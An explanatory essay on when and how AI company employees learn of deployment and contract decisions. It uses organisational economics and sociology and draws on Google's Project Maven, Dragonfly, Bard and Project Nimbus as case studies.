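# What AI company staff know about deployment decisions, and when they learn it

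## How a deployment decision is made and who knows about it at each stage

A deployment decision is a decision to release an AI model, or to supply it to a particular customer for specific uses. For example, a company may put a chatbot on sale before its safety tests are complete, or license a language model to a defence ministry. Executives make most of these decisions, with help from lawyers and sales staff. The researchers and engineers who built the model often have strong views about its use, but they often hear of the decision late. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks.

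An executive may spend months negotiating price, permitted uses and security with a government department, while the engineers who built the model learn from the news that the contract has been signed. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google, lobbied for months against a classified military agreement. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), Turner describes learning from a group chat at 11:45 pm that the company had signed it. Engineers, in turn, may know of a failed test that nobody has mentioned to the directors.

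### The seven stages

A large contract usually passes through seven stages. Companies differ in how many people they include at each stage, so the table shows only a typical pattern.

| Stage | What happens | Who normally knows |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Sales staff and a possible customer discuss what the customer wants | Sales staff, one or two executives, perhaps an engineer who gives a demonstration |
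| Bid or negotiation | The two sides exchange prices, permitted uses and draft clauses | The same people, with lawyers, finance staff and security staff |
| Internal approval | Executives accept or reject the terms, and reviewers may examine them | Senior executives, reviewers, and directors if the deal is large |
| Signature or launch | The company binds itself | The people who approved the deal |
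| Announcement | The company, the customer or a journalist makes the deal public | Everyone else, including most of the people who built the model |
| Delivery | Engineers install, adapt and support the model | The engineers on the project; sometimes only the customer sees the actual use |
| Renewal | The two sides extend, amend or end the contract | Account managers, lawyers and executives, plus any staff who kept a note of the date |

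Some contracts never reach the announcement stage, and then most staff learn of them by accident or not at all.

A public release follows the same sequence, but people in the company learn about it in a different order. The people who trained the model have known about it from the beginning, and the people who tested it know its faults better than any executive does. But they may not know the launch date, or that somebody has decided to launch without the usual review. Directors can know less than either group.

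Commitment is the stage after which reversing a decision has serious legal, financial or political consequences. It usually comes when the company signs a contract or launches the deployment. But a chief executive may commit the company earlier by personally promising a minister, and a contract that either side can cancel at a month's notice may commit it to very little. Staff have timely influence if they get a chance to change the decision or its terms before commitment. Leaders can provide that chance through consultation, in which they give staff information and hear their views before deciding, without giving them a veto.

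### What a reversal costs

An example with invented numbers shows why the date matters. Suppose leaders will change a contract whenever ignoring their staff's objections would cost more than making the change, and they estimate that ignoring them would cost $10 million in resignations, failed recruitment and bad publicity. While the contract is still a draft, adding a ban on some use would cost $2 million in legal work, delay and a lower price, so leaders add the ban. Once both sides have signed, getting out would cost $30 million in damages and lost government business, so leaders keep the contract even though the same staff object just as strongly.

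Pressure also takes time to build, because people have to find one another, agree on a text and collect signatures. If it grows by $2 million a week from the day staff hear of the deal, and amending the contract after executives have approved the draft costs $5 million, staff need at least two and a half weeks' notice. If they hear ten days before the contract is signed, they can build a little under $3 million, and it goes through unchanged. At renewal the cost of walking away drops again, perhaps to $3 million, and the same group could win.

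On these numbers, leaders who keep quiet until they have signed are worse off, because they save the $2 million amendment but then suffer $10 million of resignations and bad press. They gain from silence only if most of that harm never happens because staff see a signed contract and conclude that protest is pointless. If only $1 million of harm follows, they come out $1 million ahead. The outcome therefore depends on what staff do after the contract is signed, and on what leaders expect them to do.

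Early notice doesn't help staff who can apply little pressure. Current and former Google employees told Fortune (2026) that workers have less leverage over the company's policies than they did in 2018, when threats of resignation and a petition with thousands of signatures could sway its leaders. In the example, if the pressure from staff fell from $10 million to $1 million, leaders would not amend even the draft.

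### Voice and exit

The usual terms for what staff can do come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. The book describes two ways people can respond when they notice a firm, organisation or state declining. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change things from within, by complaining to a manager, petitioning or protesting publicly. Economists had concentrated on exit and political scientists on voice, and Hirschman thought each group was missing half of the subject.

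Leaving and complaining affect each other. People take a complaint more seriously when they believe the speaker might leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, who are also the most likely to complain, tend to leave first. Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean the attachment that keeps such people in the organisation long enough for their complaints to have an effect.

An engineer who objects to a deployment can resign (exit) at any stage, but can ask for a different clause (voice) only while the contract is still being drafted. Unhappy staff who learn of a contract late are therefore more likely to resign, which has the least effect on that contract. A wave of resignations may, however, lead leaders to expect more pressure from staff next time.

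### Structural secrecy

Staff can be unaware of a decision even when no one has hidden it. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure and its ties to regulators keep people from knowing and understanding what goes on inside it. The idea came from a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the booster rockets, advised hours before the launch against flying below 53°F because cold endangered the rubber seals between booster segments. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

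Vaughan found no broken rules at NASA, although critics had accused managers of breaking them to conceal trouble with the boosters. In a large organisation, people in one unit don't see most of what other units do. Specialisation, rank and distance separate people who know about different parts of the same problem, and one group may not understand another's technical language. Attempts to fix this can make it worse. A rule that sends every document to everyone produces piles of paper that nobody reads, and a summary for executives has to leave things out.

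NASA had built a procedure to prevent this. Before every launch, engineers circulated their risk assessments and defended them aloud to critics from outside their group. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the critics could not redo the engineering, so they could challenge only what the engineers chose to present. An AI company's deployment review board, an internal body that must examine a release or contract before it goes ahead, is in the same position if all its information comes from the team seeking approval.

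The last discussion before the Challenger launch was a teleconference of 34 people at three sites. At a critical moment the contractor's staff left the line to confer. Their managers came back recommending a launch, and nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at those sites had expected a cancellation. Vaughan later wrote, in a chapter of a NASA history volume (2006), that nobody had told a safety representative about the call.

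The same chapter includes a case in which staff knew about a problem in time, but this did not prevent an accident. After foam struck the shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, videos of the impact circulated widely within NASA, and safety staff attended the management meetings. They had little authority and raised no challenge, and Columbia was lost on its return.

Vaughan's evidence concerns engineering risk at one government agency. With a commercial contract, unlike a worn seal, somebody usually decides who may see it. Structural secrecy is therefore a better explanation for why a researcher in London has never met the sales team in Washington than for why a particular memo went to nine people.

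### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), describes a setting in which people do have motives for silence. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it goes to whoever has the information. A boss can overrule any proposal, but one who knows much less than the subordinate and has fairly similar aims will do better by approving the subordinate's suggestion.

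Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects. The principal learns the value of every project with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by spending effort. An informed principal picks the project she likes best and gains a profit of B. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes his own favourite and the principal accepts it, for an expected profit of αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is

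EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If a busy board of directors has E = 0.2 and a well-informed executive has e = 0.9, the board makes its own choice 20% of the time. The executive's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, although the executive has no right to decide. The board could study harder, but an executive who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects.

Real authority moves downwards when senior people are overloaded, have to decide urgently, or become involved late. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who become involved only when the documents reach them usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A review board that can veto a contract but receives the file the afternoon before signing is in much the same position. Engineers seldom have formal authority over a contract, but they may have real authority over a question only they can answer, such as whether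 a proposed safeguard works.

In the model, an agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's may also withhold information, for fear that a well-informed principal will overrule him. An executive who expects the board to dislike a contract is in that situation. His position toward staff is slightly different, because they cannot overrule him but can leave. The basic model has no option to quit, because no decision in it leaves the agent worse off than inaction would. Aghion and Tirole note that quitting enters naturally once the principal's preferred project can impose a substantial loss on the agent, which fairly describes an engineer with a moral objection to a weapons contract.

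This is a theoretical account without data from any company, and from the outside the strategic silence it describes looks much like Vaughan's structural kind. Who was left out can help distinguish them. Structural ignorance should be scattered, with leaders as badly informed about some matters as engineers are about others. If the uninformed people are mainly those whose objections could have changed the decision, it is more likely that somebody chose not to tell them.

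### Secrecy that is required and secrecy that is chosen

Leaders have ordinary reasons to keep a pending deal quiet. A rival that learns a bidder's price can undercut it. A customer may abandon talks if the press reports them, and each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. A large contract can move a listed company's share price, and trading on that news before it is public is illegal, so lawyers prefer to keep the list of insiders short. Staff can learn about classified work only if they have a security clearance and a specific need for the information.

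Some of these reasons for secrecy are more binding than others. No executive can waive classification, but it often covers the details of a military project and not its existence. An engineer may therefore be barred from describing a system while the chief executive is free to say that the company has a defence customer. Securities law in the United States punishes insider trading and improper tips, but it does not stop a company from sharing inside information with employees who owe it a duty of confidence. European Union law is stricter and allows people to pass on inside information only in the normal course of their work. Leaders who keep quiet for fear of leaks or competitors have chosen to do so, perhaps wisely. A confidentiality clause binds the company once signed, but the company had a say in its wording.

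Clarifai, a New York company that makes image-recognition software, joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone footage. WIRED's *Startup Working on Contentious Pentagon AI Project Was Hacked* reported that in the summer of 2017 a sign reading "Chamber of secrets" appeared on the door of the windowless room where the Maven team worked, a joke about the rule against discussing the project with colleagues. BloombergQuint's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reported that four former employees said chief executive Matt Zeiler's lack of candour had damaged morale and trust, and that at least two people left over their concerns. Some staff objected to the military work, but former employees interviewed for NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used To Build Weapons* also recalled plenty of colleagues who were comfortable with Maven, and others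 who resented the secrecy around it.

Zeiler publicly defended the project in June 2018 in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), writing that its goal was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians and that the company was using the same technology it offered to any developer. By then, at least, Zeiler could say publicly that the company was taking part and why. If Zeiler could have told the staff this a year earlier, that part of the secrecy was a choice, whatever rules applied inside the room.

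Companies can be compared on three questions even when their customers and legal duties differ. The first is when staff learned of the decision, including what stage it had reached as well as the date. The second is how they learned of it and responded, whether through an official notice, a review board, a union, a leak or a newspaper. The third is what changed as a result. This is the hardest to answer, because leaders who amend a contract after a petition may have been responding to a court, a competitor or the customer.

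## Google and Project Maven, 2017 to 2019

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon, and most of its staff heard about it five months later. Thousands protested, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew it. The protest had less effect on this contract than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that staff can undo a deployment decision even if they learn of it late.

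The contract was for Project Maven, the programme that applies AI to drone footage. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, launched it in April 2017, when military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of Maven, describes five people staring at a screen all day and still missing a lot (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted software to do some of this work. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) says the software was meant to recognise up to 38 categories of object, such as vehicles, and to follow individuals as they came and went.

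### The award and the September emails

Colonel Drew Cukor, the marine who ran Maven day to day, thought Google had the best team in the world. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor first tried DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, and got no reply. Google Brain, another Google research group, showed little interest. Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other organisations, was looking for customers and took the work. Its chief executive, Diane Greene, was making a major push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The deal therefore came through Google's sales side, and neither research group was a party to it.

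Several large technology companies, including Amazon, competed for the work over five months. Google won in September 2017 as a subcontractor. The Pentagon awarded the contract to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, and Google supplied its AI under that contract for 18 months. Google's sales team noted that this arrangement had concealed the project.

That remark comes from an email exchange of the same month, which The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) made public. The exchange included Aileen Black and Scott Frohman of the defence sales team, Fei-Fei Li (chief scientist at Google Cloud) and some communications staff. They had no plan for telling the press. Li called the deal "red meat to the media" and worried about stories that Google was secretly building AI weapons. She advised Frohman to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication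 of AI", according to Business Insider, citing the New York Times. Black expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether it would be better to release it on Google's own terms, but Google made no announcement.

Black told colleagues that the contract ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed, and that the Defense Department would not mention Google without Google's approval. On that description, nothing stopped Google from telling its own staff, and the company later said that the footage was unclassified. According to another email from that September, reported by The Intercept (2019), Black also wanted to keep the company "under the radar" for fear that details would come out through the Freedom of Information Act. The following year, the Pentagon barred all 5,000 pages on Google's Maven work from disclosure under the act as "critical infrastructure security information".

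In the published extracts, the executives worry about journalists and Google's image but don't discuss how employees might react. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who resigned in April 2018, told Bloomberg (*Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts*, 2018) that managers seemed surprised by the response after they shared more about the programme. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later told staff that Google had always had confidential projects, but that people had a better chance of hearing about them when the company was smaller. His explanation is close to Vaughan's structural secrecy. The evidence fits a mixture of the two kinds of secrecy, in which executives chose to keep the deal from the press and their staff's ignorance was largely a by-product. A few leaked emails can't rule out a more deliberate policy.

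In October 2017, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, visited a Google laboratory and met 50 members of the team working on the project. A week later, Google Cloud staff travelled to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the software. At least 50 people at Google, which had roughly 80,000 full-time staff, therefore knew about Maven within weeks of the signing.

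### How the staff found out

The first objections came from staff senior enough to learn of Maven early. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that several senior engineers took their concerns up the hierarchy before most of the company knew the project existed.

Early in 2018 nine engineers in the cloud division went further and refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from other customers'. Commercial clouds normally keep many customers' data on the same servers. Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates needed to hold sensitive or classified government data, and an air gap was a critical part of the separate service each had built to get them. Google had neither, and without such measures it might have struggled to win part of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

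Bloomberg's account of the refusal came from four current and former employees. One person said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers out and postponed the feature; another said the group got the feature's scope reduced. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and the employees described the engineers' boycott as a catalyst for the larger protests. The feature was not especially hard to build, and Google could easily have found others to do it.

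Most staff outside the cloud unit learned of Maven in February 2018, when an employee wrote an unauthorised post on Google's internal social network and questions spread across message boards and a mailing list. Conger and Cameron published the first press report on 6 March, about a week after the mailing list discussion and roughly a third of the way through the 18-month contract.

Google discussed Project Maven with its staff too late for it to count as consultation, because the decision was already five months old. At the weekly all-hands meeting in March, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid working on military technology asked how to tell management that the project was not acceptable. Sergey Brin, one of the founders, replied that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Managers also held three town halls on the ethics of AI.

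In April, Greene told a town hall that she was sorry the company had signed the contract before it had internal guidelines for such work, Fortune reported, citing the defence news site Defense One. She said that Google was now drafting ethical principles and would not take on more of Maven, or anything similar, until they existed. So when the sales team was negotiating the deal in 2017, nobody could have tested it against such a company standard.

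By then a group of organisers was campaigning against Maven by making sure somebody asked about it at every weekly meeting, counting the people who resigned over it, and handing out stickers. A few employees went on "interview strike", refusing to help recruit staff. The group's letter to Pichai asked Google to cancel the project and to adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,000 signatures when it reached the New York Times in April, and eventually nearly 5,000.

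About a dozen people resigned. Gizmodo (2018) found that their objections ranged from the ethics of AI in drone warfare to a complaint that executives had become less open about controversial business decisions and less interested in hearing objections. Many wrote accounts of why they were leaving, and colleagues collected these in an internal document, so their arguments remained inside the company after they left. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who left over Maven, called it "such a betrayal". Her own work would have enabled later stages of the project.

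### Nine million dollars

Even after the news broke, Greene gave staff a wrong figure, telling a company meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 summary, Black had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. Black added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year."

The Intercept took that last figure to be the revenue Google expected, and other outlets repeated that interpretation. Black's sentence is ambiguous, because "spend" could equally mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme, of which Google would receive only a share. The $15 million figure is not ambiguous in this way, and it is two-thirds more than the sum Greene gave.

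The low figure also made Maven look like a minor experiment, and Google's spokesperson publicly called it a pilot. Black had told colleagues that Maven was "directly related" to moving the Defense Department to the cloud, apparently a reference to JEDI. The Pentagon was speeding up Google's cloud security certification, which Black called "priceless". An engineer deciding in March 2018 whether Maven was worth opposing would have wanted to know that the sales team saw it as a way into a much larger business.

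Greene corrected the figure on 8 June, a week after announcing that the contract would lapse. "I did not always have accurate information," she wrote to staff. This may well be true, since The Intercept does not list her among the people on the September thread. If so, the head of the division knew less about the price than her own sales team. But she also wrote that she regretted not sending the correction earlier. She had held it back because she expected it to leak and start another round of press coverage. For part of the protest, then, she knew the figure was wrong and let staff go on believing it.

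### The defence of the work

Google said publicly that Maven used open-source software on unclassified footage, flagged images for human review, and was "for non-offensive uses only". Executives told worried staff that the project was defensive. Some also argued that it supported "our" military, but this did not always persuade a workforce spread across the world.

Pentagon officials feared falling behind China, and Maven's team believed that better intelligence would save lives. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that Cukor gave some suppliers a book about civilian efforts to rescue Yazidi women whom Islamic State had abducted. Cukor thought American forces might have been able to mount a rescue if AI had given them better intelligence at the time. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021,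 a member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for delaying technology that, in the member's view, would have saved them.

That claim is hard to test, and Maven's early performance gives reason for caution. When the team first sent its algorithms to Somalia, operators there found them useless and disconnected them. The algorithms later spotted a man hiding in bushes whom every human analyst had missed, but more than half of their detections at that stage were wrong. A Google engineer who opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say such technology will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this goes too far, since software can plainly notice civilians whom a tired analyst overlooks, but considers automation's overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. Faster targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes.

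Google's description of the work as "non-offensive" now looks less accurate. According to Manson, Cukor wanted Google to provide a kind of "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an operator could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. In an internal Google timeline, the initial focus was on detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects, but the team was also considering how to meet the customer's wish for "more challenging use-cases". Google's statement may have described the first deliverable accurately but left out what the customer hoped to do next. The staff who feared a step towards targeting had less information than the executives, but on this point they were closer to what Cukor wanted.

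### What the protest changed

Greene announced at the cloud unit's Friday meeting on 1 June 2018 that there would be no follow-on contract. "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," she told staff (The Washington Times, 2018). The petition had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google kept working on it until it expired in March 2019, nine months after the announcement. Google's algorithms supported American operations in Afghanistan until the end. Staff learned of the first contract after Google had committed to it, which was too late to influence it, but they did influence the decision not to renew.

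Kraus reports that the Maven team kept using the algorithms Google had made after the contract expired, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. GeekWire identifies the company as Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up. Staff protest does not appear in these accounts of Apple's decision, which seems to have been based on Apple's own policy.

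Google also kept a role in Maven as a supplier. Around the end of February 2019, Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, wrote to staff that an unnamed technology company was taking over the work and would run some of it on Google's cloud. According to the email, which The Intercept (2019) obtained, the company would use ordinary computing services and not Google's AI products. Walker said that Google's new internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. "Google left Maven" is therefore a poor description of what happened, although renting out servers is a smaller contribution than building the image recognition, and a fair-minded opponent of Maven might accept the distinction. This time, staff learned of the arrangement from an executive who presented it as settled.

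The larger piece of work that Google gave up was Cukor's digital map. After the announcement, Cukor called Palantir, a data-analysis company, which built the map as the Maven Smart System. Every American combatant command now uses it. The protest kept Google's engineers from building it, which mattered a lot to people who did not want to work on weapons, but the military still got its system. Losing Google did hurt the Defense Department, at least for a time. The Center for Public Integrity described the department as "reeling" from the rejection and unsure how to win over Silicon Valley.

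Google did more to meet the petition's other demand, at least in its written policy. In June 2018 it published AI Principles that ruled out building weapons, though it kept the right to work with the military in other areas.

Executives disagreed about how much of this the staff had caused. According to OSnews, relaying Gizmodo, Greene said that Google would not choose Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Pichai told a conference later that year, "We don't run the company by referendum," and said that the decision had come from listening to people who actually build AI. The two accounts overlap, because many of the people Pichai would have listened to had objections of their own. VentureBeat (2018) noted that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had signed a letter against autonomous weapons, and that DeepMind executives had voiced concern about the company's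 direction. Pichai also had a reason to play down the petition, since admitting that it had worked would have encouraged another. Greene's explanation, which she gave to her own division on the day of the announcement, is more convincing.

### Why it got as far as it did

The number of people who signed doesn't explain it alone. About 4,000 had signed by June, or about 5% of full-time staff, and the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit argued in 2021 that Google's own veterans and their families outnumbered them.

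Google's open internal channels mattered more. The company had tens of thousands of message boards and mailing lists, and until at least 2019 its policy let employees read nearly any internal document. The whole company could therefore learn of a contract from one unauthorised post, and employees angered by it could find one another within days. At Clarifai, which had its "Chamber of secrets", some staff also objected, but no petition on Google's scale followed. The two companies differed in size and in much else, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

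Google's next steps are better evidence that its leaders did not think the internal channels were harmless. In November 2019, Walker argued in an internal newsletter that the company had outgrown its policy on documents (Gallagher and Bergen, *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise*, 2019). Laura Nolan says Google closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists because of what it had learned from Maven (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

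The contract's expiry date also helped the staff. It had 13 months left when they heard of it, so they had time to organise, and Google could let it expire without breaking an agreement or paying damages, giving up only future business. If the contract had run for ten years or renewed automatically, staff would have had to make Google break it.

Surprise was probably also a factor. The Innovation Unit's director told a security forum that a well-organised group had "caught flat-footed" Google's management. Fortune (2021) took the remarks to mean that Google's leaders had since become better prepared. The director was an outsider on the customer's side, but the account agrees with Breisacher's recollection of managers who had not expected a controversy.

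Leaks to the press kept up the pressure. The letter to Pichai reached the New York Times in April, and The Intercept published the September emails on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. The gap is too short to show that the emails caused the decision, which executives may already have made. The leaks also hurt the staff. Greene said she left the $9 million figure uncorrected because of them. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer and long-time activist at Google, opposed leaking information about products because it gave management a strong justification for telling employees less.

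## Google's ethics reviews after Maven, 2018 to early 2026

Google had no ethical guidelines for military work when it signed the Maven contract. It published guidelines nine months later, and by the end of 2018 it had groups of reviewers to apply them. But the reviewers worked confidentially, and most staff knew as little about their decisions as they had about Maven.

### The rules and the reviewers

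Google's AI Principles of June 2018, reprinted in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and protecting privacy. Google also ruled out work on weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm as well, but could still go ahead with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

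In December 2018 Google described how it would apply these rules. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google had already completed more than 100 reviews. It did not say who led or sat on these groups, 9to5Google noted.

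The cloud division, which had taken on Maven, had its own committee for reviewing deals. In 2021 the committee had four senior executives, who had to decide unanimously or pass the case upwards. Frey, then one of the division's directors, wrote in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020) that the division examined such deals "well before they are signed". The committee could therefore review a deployment before Google committed to it. But it dealt with custom AI work, so it might never review a customer who bought Google's standard products.

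Elsewhere in the company, a review usually began when a product team asked for one. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, reviewers could approve a project, approve it with conditions or refuse it. If a new application might affect several product areas, the executive council made the final decision. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) cites two employees who called the reviews almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers and the cloud division's deals and products. Research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics also needed a review.

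Google launched the chatbot Bard in March 2023 after members of its responsible innovation team had submitted an evaluation saying that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. In 2021 the executive council had decided that Google should launch no large language model without a full review, and by the end of 2022 an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, had gone through eleven. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a "code red". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled the evaluation of Bard. Gennai said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with extra safeguards.

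Google asked employees to test Bard before launching it. One tester called it "a pathological liar", and nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch. Google launched it anyway. These employees had the information and time that the Maven protesters had lacked, but that did not help them when leaders thought a delay would hurt the company more than their objections would.

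Staff could see much less of the reviewers' other work. Any team could ask for advice. Google ran courses on the principles and published totals and selected cases, but it did not publish most past decisions, which reviewers treated as precedents. Frey defended this, writing that disclosing every decision would break the company's privacy commitments. Frey also considered full disclosure unnecessary, because people who disagree with a decision can still trust it if they understand how the company reached it.

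### Dragonfly

Dragonfly was a plan for a search engine in China that would censor results about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. Most of the work on it came before the AI Principles, so it tested an older rule that legal, privacy and security staff had to review every new product before launch.

The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) is based on interviews with four people who worked on Dragonfly. Only Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at Google, spoke on the record. A few executives, including Sundar Pichai, began discussing the plan in 2016, and engineers joined early in 2017. Zunger had the job of writing the privacy review. At a meeting that February, executives disclosed that the system would rely on a Chinese partner's data centres, where the government could easily access users' search records. Zunger warned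 that users could face interrogation or detention for what they looked up.

After a briefing on what the privacy and security teams planned to check, Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, replied, by Zunger's account, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The six to eight reviewers carried on and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that in China Google would find it difficult or impossible to resist government requests, or even to tell users how their data might be used.

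Zunger meant to present the report to Pichai and other leaders. They kept postponing the meeting, and when they held it in late June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security team. Zunger thought this was deliberate. Caesar Sengupta, another of Dragonfly's leaders, later wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security", according to Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*.

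Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about the project, and some of them risked being fired if they discussed it with colleagues who weren't involved. Leaders often avoided taking notes. One anonymous employee told The Intercept that the leaders' biggest fear was that "internal opposition would slow our operations". If this reading of their motives is right, the secrecy was the strategic kind that Aghion and Tirole describe, and much more deliberate than anything in the Maven emails.

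Some leaders may not have known either. Sergey Brin, who had pushed Google to leave China in 2010 because of censorship, told staff in August 2018 that he had known nothing about Dragonfly. One source believed Beaumont had tried hard to keep it from him. Beaumont had told the project's staff that Brin wanted to return to the Chinese market and barred them from raising it with Brin directly.

The Intercept revealed Dragonfly that August, when Google was aiming to launch it between January and April 2019. It then reported that Dragonfly's engineers had been collecting search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to help work out which sites to block. Google required its privacy staff to review any such use of people's searches, but they first learned of this one from the press. They confronted the executives in charge, and the engineers lost access to the data. According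 to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), losing access stopped progress on the project, and several groups of engineers moved to other work.

So the privacy team had formal authority over the data throughout, but could not use that authority until it learned the facts from a journalist. Google also faced protests from human rights groups, American senators and its own staff, and the trade war between the United States and China had slowed talks with officials in Beijing. Google had not yet launched the search engine, so the leak came early enough to affect the decision.

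### Project Nimbus

The reviewers of Project Nimbus saw the terms in advance and put their warnings in writing. Nimbus is a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract that the Israeli government awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021. It covers civilian ministries, the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency. In January 2021, about three months before Google won the contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the risks. They warned that Israeli customers might use the services in ways that violated human rights, including in the West Bank. The New York Times reported the warnings in December 2024 in *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*.

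In the internal assessment, Google also expected to have "very limited visibility" into what its customer did with the software after the contract was signed, and to be unable to restrict what the government moved onto it, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google was to form a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company, including the executives who signed the contract.

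Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, recommended that Google withhold AI tools from Israel's military and other sensitive customers. Google had done this in other countries but did not do so in Israel. The consultants also wanted the AI Principles written into the contract. Israel did not add them, though it accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy.

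That concession may mean little. After winning the contract, Google staff noted that the Israeli government's requirements would override the company's terms if the two conflicted. They also wrote that Israel could extend the deal to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". A lawyer at Israel's finance ministry told reporters that the tender did not allow Google to end the service.

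Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the contract personally and accept these risks before Google submitted its bid. The reviewers could advise Kurian but not stop the deal. Nimbus was largely made up of standard cloud products, so it may have been outside the remit of the committee of four. Google told The New York Times that it followed "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which included checking them against the AI Principles.

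Google said publicly that Nimbus was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Internally, it expected the Ministry of Defense to be its largest source of revenue under the deal, at $525 million out of $1.26 billion. The statement and the forecast could both be accurate, because a defense ministry also buys computing for unclassified work. But an employee who heard only the public statement would not have guessed that Google expected the military to be its biggest customer under the deal.

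In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at two Google offices. Police arrested nine of them, and Google fired around 50 people for taking part in protests. In October it barred staff from putting up signs or writing messages on office whiteboards without authorisation. In December the New York Times reported the internal warnings. The fired workers had therefore lost their jobs before they could point out that Google's own lawyers and consultants had shared some of their concerns. Google could reply that it fired them for the sit-ins rather than for their opinions. The warnings would have been most useful to staff in early 2021, before Google committed itself to a contract that it could hardly leave.

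### The end of the weapons and surveillance pledges

In February 2025 Google removed the passage in its AI Principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance. It cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The revised principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. They also commit Google to projects "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that July.

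Google had weighed benefits against risks since 2018, but it now applied that test to weapons too, instead of banning them. An engineer could object under the ban knowing only that the product was a weapon, but to argue that its risks outweigh its benefits, the engineer also needs to know about the customer's plans, the safeguards and the contract terms. Executives have most of that information.

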